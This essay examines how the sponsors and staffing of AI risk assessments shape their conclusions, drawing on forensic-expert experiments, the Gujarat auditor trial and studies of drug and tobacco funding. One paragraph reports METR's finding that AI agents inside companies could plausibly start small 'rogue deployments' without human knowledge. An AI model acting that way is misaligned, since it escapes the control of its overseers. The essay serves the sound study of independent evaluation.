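# How the Commissioning and Staffing of AI Risk Assessments Shape Their Conclusions

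## How a risk assessment gets its sponsor, its question and its authors

An AI risk assessment is a report or finding that states what harms an AI system may cause, how likely they are and how sure the authors are. AI companies assess their own products, especially frontier models, the most capable models of their time, but outsiders write assessments too. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to March 2023, when METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude with the companies' cooperation. In 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude model before its release and published the results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Scientific panels, forecasting groups and consultancies now do similar work. Each assessment has a sponsor, meaning whoever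 commissions or pays for it, and somebody chose its authors.

Readers run into trouble when two competent groups report different risks from the same evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that covered, among other topics, AI systems that speed up AI research. METR read a private version, along with other non-public data, and agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

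Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic or METR read the evidence better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Anthropic makes its money from the models. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its mission statement focuses on the possibility of humanity losing control of AI, and people who find that far-fetched probably do not apply for jobs there. The disagreement may come from the evidence or from who employs the assessors.

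A conflict of interest is a financial, career or intellectual stake that could bias a person's judgment, whether or not it does. A sponsor effect is a systematic tendency for conclusions to favour the sponsor, compared with work on the same question paid for by others. One contract is enough to reveal a conflict of interest, but it takes many reports to establish a sponsor effect.

### Where choices enter

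Frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A company can even decide whether to seek an outside view at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25 per cent for third-party replication, partly because the company promised outside stress tests of its safeguards only where it deemed them warranted. Once someone commissions an assessment, at least eight further choices can change its conclusion without anyone falsifying anything.

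The question and its scope come first. Kalkar and colleagues report that a July 2026 Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits for catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. An auditor could do that job perfectly without checking whether a hiring tool turns away the wrong applicants. Scope also includes the scoring method. In a joint international test of AI agents, Kenya contributed new fraud and phishing tasks but did not decide how the results were scored, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

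The time horizon a sponsor chooses can determine whether an assessment's answer is reassuring or worrying. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR also expected the plausible robustness to grow substantially within months. A sponsor who asked only about the risk in March would not have learned of that expected growth.

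The verdict on a risk assessment also depends on who has the burden of proof. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate to establish it. The report therefore failed if the company had to prove safety, but passed if critics had to prove danger.

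Statistical thresholds shift the burden of proof less visibly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of Meta's social media platforms. Such studies usually judge results by the p-value, the chance of a result at least as large if no real effect exists. Meta's researchers accepted p below 0.1 as evidence that the platform improved well-being. Collaborations that looked for harm to the 2020 American election applied a stricter correction for testing many outcomes at once. The correction raised the p-value for one result, a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, from 0.015 to 0.076. The result was therefore counted as no effect, although it would have met the looser threshold. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, but applying it only to harms creates bias.

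The choice of authors can extend to individuals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company, including Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds for screening, but they still give OpenAI a say over who assesses it.

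Authors can weigh only the evidence they are allowed to see and use. Apollo Research, another of the four, can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

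Drafting a report can hide disagreement among its experts. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the United Nations panel presented a smooth consensus among forty experts and added only that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell from that sentence which points were contested or by how many members.

A sponsor can influence an assessment if it has the right to approve the text before publication. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Apollo's newer terms are looser. They let OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Companies can also influence a report without a right to approve it. METR gave the four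 companies no such right over the public text of its *Frontier Risk Report*, but disclosed that its need for good working relationships affected some judgment calls, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The last decision is whether to publish at all. The same METR pilot let any company withdraw silently before it had approved the release of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether any others joined and withdrew.

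### Allegiance, selection, capture, and a more innocent explanation

If assessments paid for by AI companies do reach milder conclusions than others, there could be several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

An allegiance effect is a shift in an expert's judgment caused by being hired by one side. With the same file, the expert would have written something different for the other side. Nobody can observe both versions, so the clean test is to assign experts to sides at random and compare the two groups.

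A selection effect is a difference in conclusions that arises because sponsors pick, or attract, people who already hold certain views. If five of ten qualified experts consider a model dangerous, a worried donor can hire from those five and a company from the five who do not. The two sponsors will receive opposing reports, both sincere, without any expert having changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the corporate version "industrial selection": the company funds researchers whose views and methods suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. Funding leads to publications, which lead to promotion, so the favoured views can gain standing across the field over the years. An experiment that assigned experts to sponsors at random would miss this effect because it would remove the sponsor's choice. It is more useful to look at what the experts believed before they were hired.

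Capture is a lasting condition in which an institution meant to serve the public serves the interests of those it assesses or of the officials above it. It can outlast a complete change of staff, because new staff depend on the same people for access and money. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which leaves it open to industry and ideological capture. METR's remarks about working relationships describe the sort of pressure that could lead to capture. They are weak evidence that capture has happened, because METR published them itself and later published a finding about Anthropic's warning threshold that the company probably did not welcome.

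Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding should weaken an auditor's allegiance to the client, but it would do little about selection if the company still chose the auditor.

Conclusions may also differ for innocent reasons, because sponsors may ask different questions or buy work of different quality. The American and British institutes tested Claude for biological, cyber and software capabilities and for the strength of its safeguards. A company that asks whether one product is ready for release has a narrower question and may honestly reach a milder answer. Company money can also buy the better study. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments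 rather than repeat them because, it says, few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure. Even if a cheaper outside test had looked more alarming, the company's result might still have been right. Poor quality does not prove bad faith either. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one, a mistake that tiredness could explain as easily as bias.

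### Why a gap between two reports does not prove bias

Let T be the true probability of some harm. A company estimates it at T + a and a non-profit at T + b, where a and b are their errors. The gap between the two estimates is

(T + b) − (T + a) = b − a.

If the company's figure is 1 per cent and the non-profit's is 10 per cent, the gap is nine points whatever the true figure is. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the whole gap is the non-profit's error. If it is 10 per cent, the whole gap is the company's error, and if it is 5 per cent, both are wrong in opposite directions. The size of the gap therefore cannot show who was biased. Pointing out that one party had a sponsor does not help, because both did.

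In some fields an experimenter can get round this, for example by planting an error in a set of accounts and seeing which auditors report it. Long-range AI risk assessments can't be checked this way, because the harm lies in the future and may happen once or never. If the period passes without a catastrophe, that does little to separate the rival estimates. Someone who said 1 per cent gave that outcome a probability of 0.99, and someone who said 10 per cent gave it 0.90. The ratio is 1.1, so a reader who started out undecided should now favour the lower figure by 11 to 10. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of use.

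Warnings also affect the risks they describe. If an alarming report leads a company to strengthen its safeguards, years may pass without incident whether or not the alarm was justified. Models also keep changing. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators tested, so a good record for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

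Some comparisons are informative even when the right answer is unknown. If experts are assigned to the two sides at random and the two groups still disagree on average, being hired must have shifted the conclusions of at least one group. Comparing two texts by the same author can also help. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up could plausibly be greater than that. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both versions had the same author and subject, but the public one sounded more certain that the speed-up was below two. This difference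 doesn't settle the motive, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

### Who produces AI risk assessments in December 2026

The arrangements are changing quickly, partly because companies pledged in a White House accord of September 2026 to use outside auditors or evaluators. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings. Terms vary in practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR publishes its own results on the company. Anthropic has no veto over those results, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still make redactions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls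 its own report, but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

| Producer | Who pays | Who picks the authors | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, such as Anthropic in its Risk Reports | The company | The company | The company |
| Hired auditors, such as Accenture at Anthropic | The company under assessment | The company picks the firm | Depends on the contract |
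| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Transluce | Donors and some public money; companies supply free model use or computing | The evaluator, though OpenAI approves Transluce's on-site staff | Usually no outright veto under the 2026 terms; companies can redact, and OpenAI bars results on internal-only models |
| Government centres, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The centre's managers | In principle, the department above the centre |
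| International panels, such as the UN's | For the UN panel, three governments and a private fund | Member states, from the Secretary-General's shortlist | Unclear for the UN panel; on the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary line by line |
| Forecasting groups, such as the Forecasting Research Institute | Mostly philanthropic donors | The group recruits its own forecasters | The group itself |

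The last column understates the companies' power, because a company that cannot block a report can often withhold the access the report requires. METR lists fifteen evaluations of particular models, and it carried out twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all of them covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

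## Experiments that assign experts and auditors to a paymaster

Sponsors usually choose their experts, so a gap between two sides' reports mixes the allegiance effect with the selection effect. Random assignment separates them. Suppose two sides dispute how dangerous an offender is. Let Y(P) be the risk score an expert would give if the prosecution hired them, and Y(D) the score the same expert would give for the defence. In court, the gap between the average prosecution score and the average defence score equals A + S, where

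A = the average of Y(P) − Y(D) among the prosecution's experts

S = the average Y(D) among the prosecution's experts minus the average Y(D) among the defence's experts

A six-point gap in court could come from the allegiance effect, the selection effect or both. If a coin toss decides who works for whom, the two groups are alike on average before they start, so any gap beyond chance is due to allegiance.

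About twenty American states can confine sex offenders in hospital after their sentences end, relying on experts' forecasts of reoffending. In an early study of such trials, opposing experts who scored the same offenders for psychopathy reached an agreement coefficient of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*. The differences consistently favoured the side that had hired the expert. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) points out that such data cannot distinguish between lawyers seeking out sympathetic experts and experts shifting their judgments after being hired.

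### The same files for the prosecution and the defence

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) staged a fake consultation. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training on two risk instruments. In return, the experts would come back a few weeks later and score offender files, at $100 a file, for a legal client they believed was real. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned.

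Each expert then spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who was in on the experiment. He posed as a defence attorney to some, and remarked that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". He posed to the others as a prosecutor who brought only a select and more dangerous group to trial. He hinted at future paid work in both roles. The experts all drew on the same four real cases, and a government research grant paid their fees whichever side they thought they served. The researchers discarded the data from four people who saw through the deception. *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (Arbiyah, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) gives the final groups as 50 experts for the prosecution and 49 for the defence.

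The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R. Clinicians using the PCL-R rate traits such as glibness and superficial charm, up to a total of 40 points. The Static-99R converts facts such as age and past convictions into a score of up to 12, which corresponds to a rate of reoffending in earlier samples.

On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's experts did. The researchers had included a fourth offender, who was very low in psychopathy, to see whether scores would hit a floor. Differences on the Static-99R were mostly in the same direction but smaller. They were statistically significant in only one of the four cases, according to the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013).

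Murrie and colleagues report effects of up to d = 0.85. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group:

d = (average for the prosecution − average for the defence) / standard deviation

The effect size d allows comparison between instruments with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that the average prosecution expert gives a higher score than about 80 per cent of defence experts. If one expert were drawn at random from each side, the prosecution's expert would give the higher score about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the hiring side had no effect.

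The researchers also compared every possible pairing of opposing experts, since a court typically hears one from each side. In 29 per cent of pairings, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. That baseline looks too low, because experts on the same side disagreed a great deal. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35. A three-point gap with a d of 0.85 implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and at that spread about 11 per cent of pairings would show the six-point gap without any allegiance. Adding a three-point shift raises the figure to 27 per cent, close to what the researchers found. Allegiance therefore probably more than doubled the number of large gaps, rather than increasing it tenfold as Boccaccini's baseline implies.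 Even that smaller effect is serious, because a PCL-R score of 30 is a common threshold for judging someone dangerous.

Not every expert showed the bias, and the researchers found that experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not predict who did. The result did not come from a few extreme partisans. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to the bias, participants named people unlike themselves. Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. An expert's sincere assurance of neutrality is therefore weak evidence, and biased experts are hard to screen out.

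The most likely reason the PCL-R moved more is that scoring it takes more inference. Two experts with the same file should agree on an offender's age, but they can honestly differ about charm, and slight leanings on many such items add up. However, a structured tool may only shift evaluators' discretion from scoring to reporting. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a study by Chevalier and colleagues of how evaluators present Static-99R scores. Defence evaluators preferred five-year reoffending rates from routine samples, while prosecution evaluators preferred ten-year rates from high-risk samples. Evaluators can therefore present the same score to a court as a lower or a higher risk. They were not randomly assigned to sides, so selection may explain part of the pattern.

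Murrie's experiment has two limits that matter for designing a remedy. First, every expert worked for one side, so the results cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Second, the treatment combined an employer, a partisan conversation with a lawyer and the hope of more work. If the conversation caused most of the bias, paying experts from a neutral fund would help little unless someone also kept the lawyers away from them. The researchers thought the experiment underestimated the bias, because real experts may deal with a lawyer for months and can choose whom to interview.

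### Leanings that experts bring with them

Murrie's experiment was designed to exclude the selection effect. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) examined one part of that effect, the experts' choice of client. Neal mailed questionnaires to 962 American forensic psychologists and analysed responses from 206 who practised where the death penalty existed and had answered the key questions. They rated their support for the death penalty from 1 to 9 and said whether they would take capital cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court.

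| Would accept capital cases from | Share of the 206 | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 68% | 3.33 |
| None | 20% | 2.69 |
| The defence, or the defence and the court | 9% | 2.04 |
| The court only | 3% | 3.24 |
| The prosecution, or the prosecution and the court | 0% | – |

Each extra point of support more than tripled the odds that a psychologist would work for anyone rather than refuse only the prosecution. This self-selection occurred in only one direction and involved a small minority, while two-thirds of the sample would work for any side. Neal measured what psychologists said they would do, not what they did, and asked about their attitudes in the same mailing, so some may have wanted to look open-minded. She also did not study how lawyers choose among willing experts, which could account for more of the selection.

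Her figures suggest that psychologists willing to do capital work may share a bias, which random assignment cannot remove. Those who refused all capital work opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who accepted some. The sample as a whole averaged 3.08, compared with 4.83 among 2,849 people in the scale's original validation studies. If a court drew its experts by lot from those willing to serve, both sides would get similar experts, but the whole group could still lean one way compared with the profession or the public.

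### Attempts to train the bias away

If hiring shifts experts' judgement, a better method of reasoning might correct it. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested a method that Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the rival explanations and all the evidence, then marks in a matrix whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst discards items that fit every explanation equally well, since they don't help to choose between explanations, and then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to counter the habit of gathering evidence for the explanation one already prefers.

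The 159 participants were German psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess whether a witness statement is credible. They first read a letter and a record of a phone call from the party that had supposedly hired them, then an ambiguous file about alleged child sexual abuse. That party was the defence, the court, or the accessory prosecution (a lawyer who represents the victim alongside the public prosecutor). About half the participants used Heuer's matrix. The rest followed standard German practice, which already requires experts to consider alternative explanations and try to rule them out.

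Overall credibility ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly by employer. Across both methods, they averaged about 27 for the accessory prosecution, 28 for the court and 20 for the defence. The researchers also scored the evidence that each participant called most important, from −1 if all of it favoured the defence to +1 if all favoured the accusation. These scores did differ significantly by employer. Every group leaned towards doubting the statement, as German experts learn to do, but participants working for the defence leaned 0.19 further than those working for the accessory prosecution.

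The employer explained almost the same share of the variation in the experts' ratings (3.6 per cent) as in the evidence they stressed (3.9 per cent), so the study does not show that allegiance affected only the evidence. The p-values, 0.060 for the ratings and 0.047 for the evidence, fell just either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Both results fit a small allegiance effect, but neither is strong evidence for one. The study could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings, because the researchers could not find enough people who knew the subject to reach the planned 206 participants.

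The matrix did not significantly affect the ratings or the choice of evidence. Among participants working for the defence, the evidence score was more one-sided with the matrix (−0.94) than without it (−0.80), but that difference could be due to chance. Otzipka and Volbert suspect that the method may organise a biased assessment without correcting it, because it gives no firm rules for rating or weighing each item. Their participants had no previous training in the method, and more practice might have helped.

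Earlier attempts to remove allegiance bias also had little success. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions* (Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020), students received an abuse case with a letter from the defence or the prosecution. The letters shifted their judgements in all three experiments, which had 143, 139 and 123 participants. Neither telling students to look for points on both sides nor giving them three possible scenarios removed the effect.

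Arbiyah and colleagues thought the scenarios might have come too late, after students had already formed a view, so they gave students the scenarios before the case file. In a first experiment with 150 students, this made no difference. The second, with 205, was meant to test whether scenarios protect against allegiance, but the letters produced no allegiance effect, even though they came from the earlier study. Scenarios made students slightly more sceptical of the suspect's guilt, but this effect appeared only when the researchers pooled both experiments.

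That failure should lower confidence that a partisan letter reliably biases its reader. Otzipka and Volbert report that McAuliff and Arter found allegiance mainly where the evidence did not clearly favour one conclusion, so the effect may depend heavily on the case. Arbiyah and colleagues describe three studies in which considering alternatives reduced bias, but that bias came from an early hypothesis or suspicion, with no paymaster involved. No instruction in the allegiance trials has worked convincingly. Changing the expert's incentives seems more promising.

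### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the incentives in a working market. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. In principle, the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost perhaps 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

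The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
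- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, as the back-checks measured it. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues compared these with the auditors' readings and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93 per cent of these plants as compliant, while the colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. The auditors also put 73 per cent of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. Auditors could invent a report of bare compliance at little expense, and it was unlikely to attract attention.

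The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported too many chimney readings just under the limit. Better auditors joining the new scheme cannot account for the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had chosen them. On the smaller set of readings that the colleges had repeated, the same-firm difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Most of the gap looks like allegiance, in the sense used for the forensic experts, or at least like the effect of incentives on the same firms.

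Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, they emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities for a small excess, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the fall depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only just significant.

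#### A package whose parts nobody tested separately

The trial is the best evidence for assigned auditors, but it does not show how much of the 80 per cent each reform contributed. Every treated plant got the assigned auditor, the central fund and the back-checks together, and the accuracy bonus applied to all of them in the second year.

Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on the bonus. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the scheme got it at the same time, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed.

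Duflo and colleagues expected the reforms to depend on one another. Under assignment, a plant cannot dismiss a strict auditor, and an auditor gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. But if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, the assigned auditor may still make them up. Without back-checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee without taking the measurements, and the plant can still offer a bribe. Without assignment, auditors still have a reason to please the next client, even if their work is back-checked. This reasoning is plausible but untested, and a regulator who adopts only one of the reforms cannot count on the trial's results.

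*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo and colleagues, describes a parallel experiment in the same state that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but according to the preliminary analysis, the extra inspections alone did not significantly reduce pollution.

### What carries over to AI

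AI companies that hire their own auditors, as Anthropic has hired Accenture, have the same basic arrangement as Gujarat's plants had before the reform. But it would be unfair to infer the same rate of false reporting, because many of Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may restrain auditors better in a market with few firms, but note that reputation has failed in concentrated American markets without regulatory oversight.

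The forensic experiments carry over more directly. Deciding whether a company's safety evidence is adequate, or whether a group of AI agents could plausibly escape control, is more like rating someone's charm than looking up their age. The evidence is often ambiguous, and McAuliff and Arter found allegiance when the evidence was ambiguous. None of these studies tested AI evaluators, so the d of 0.85 doesn't predict how large the effect would be among them. Evaluators who publish under their own names may be more careful than psychologists who score files in private, but they also deal with companies for longer than the 15 minutes in the experiment and may want to be invited back. Structured templates for AI risk assessments may have other merits, but the trials of Heuer's matrix and the alternative scenarios give little reason to expect them to eliminate allegiance.

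Back-checks are harder to apply to AI risk assessments. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. A second team estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe can only offer another judgement, and if both teams come from the same pool, they may share the same error. Without a trusted measurement, there is no basis for an accuracy bonus and little to stop an assigned auditor from collecting a flat fee for superficial work.

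Parts of an AI assessment can still be checked by repeating them. Another team can rerun a capability test on the same version of a model, try the same attacks on its safeguards, or recount a staff survey. A regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck a random fifth of these results, much as in the Gujarat experiment. The final judgement about catastrophic risk can't be rechecked in this way, but the regulator could still assign the auditor instead of letting the company choose. Murrie's results make this worth doing, because they show that an employer can shift the conclusions of sincere experts. However, the 80 per cent reduction in Gujarat does not show how much assigning auditors alone would achieve.

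Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical alternative to back-checks, planting a change to see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could plant a known flaw in a test model to learn whether an AI auditor searches carefully, but this would not show whether the auditor's estimate of catastrophic risk is right.

Assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and, as Neal's survey suggests, those who volunteer may share a leaning. Auditors also need time to learn an AI company's systems. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, which would reduce the time spent learning but give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

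## Statistical comparisons of sponsors and committee members in other fields

Sponsors rarely let anyone assign their experts at random, so most of the evidence about sponsors comes from comparing finished studies. Researchers sort the studies by who paid for or wrote them and count how often each group reached the conclusion the sponsor would have liked. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, hundreds of such comparisons have appeared since the mid-1990s on industry funding of medical trials alone. These comparisons cover real contracts and careers, which the forensic experiments could only imitate, but they cannot separate allegiance from selection.

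### Drug companies and their trials

Most of these comparisons report a risk ratio, which is the share of one group with some outcome divided by the share of another group. The word "risk" is a leftover from medicine, and the outcome can be anything, including a favourable conclusion. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides counts for 409 trials in which companies paid some or all of the costs:

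| Who paid | Results favoured the company's product | Results did not | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | 279 | 24 | 92.1% |
| Companies and others together | 85 | 21 | 80.2% |

The risk ratio is 92.1 / 80.2 = 1.15, so trials funded only by companies were 15 per cent more likely to favour the product. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, runs from about 1.04 to 1.27.

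Many articles instead report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of a favourable result are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones, which gives 279 / 24 = 11.6 for the first row and 85 / 21 = 4.0 for the second. The odds ratio is therefore 2.9. This does not mean that a favourable result was almost three times as likely in the first row, since a share of 80 per cent cannot triple. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the shares only when the outcome is rare.

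*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the standard summary of this literature, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry studies more often found that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95 per cent interval 1.17 to 1.37) and more often reached a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would.

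Sloppy science does not seem to be the reason. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry and other studies on four standard checks for bias in medical trials: whether the researchers randomised patients properly, whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, whether too many patients dropped out and whether the researchers reported only some of their outcomes. Industry studies were 25 per cent more likely to pass the check on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment.

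These checks assess how well a trial answers its question, but a sponsor can also influence the answer by choosing the question. If a company compares its new drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, it can get a flattering result from a perfectly randomised and blinded trial, which would pass an audit that looked only at its methods.

Some of the gap arises later, when researchers write up their results. Conclusions were less likely to agree with the study's own results in industry studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). This estimate comes from only six papers. An outside reader can check for this kind of disagreement without repeating any research, provided the sponsor publishes both the results and the conclusions.

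The evidence is thinnest on safety, which is the part closest to AI risk assessment. Only four papers compared how industry and other studies reported harms. The risk ratio was 1.37, larger than the ratio for efficacy, but its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. The data are therefore consistent with a large industry bias, no bias, or a sizable difference in the other direction. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of this evidence very low, compared with moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

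### Tobacco companies and reviews of passive smoking

Review articles resemble risk assessments more closely than drug trials do, because they mostly weigh existing evidence rather than produce new data. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

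Authors with tobacco ties found no harm in 94 per cent of their reviews, against 13 per cent for other authors, a risk ratio of 7. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news report in the BMJ, described authors with tobacco ties as "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but 88 is an odds ratio. For the risk ratio to be 88, the other authors would have had to reach that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of their reviews. A risk ratio of 7 is still very large for this literature. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review, the tobacco tie was the only factor associated with the conclusion.

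Two features of these reviews probably widened the gap. BMJ reported that very few authors had worked systematically, so most were free to choose which studies to discuss. Three-quarters of the articles also did not disclose their funders, so readers could not easily take the funding into account.

Tobacco is an extreme case, so there is little reason to expect a ratio of 7 elsewhere. The industry had much to lose from one particular answer and could look for scientists who already doubted it, so the ratio may reflect the selection of those scientists as much as their allegiance to the industry. Reviews in the rest of medicine show a less dramatic pattern. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, considered it uncertain whether authors' financial conflicts are associated with different results, but still advise readers to treat the conclusions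 of conflicted reviews with scepticism.

### Central banks that judge their own policy

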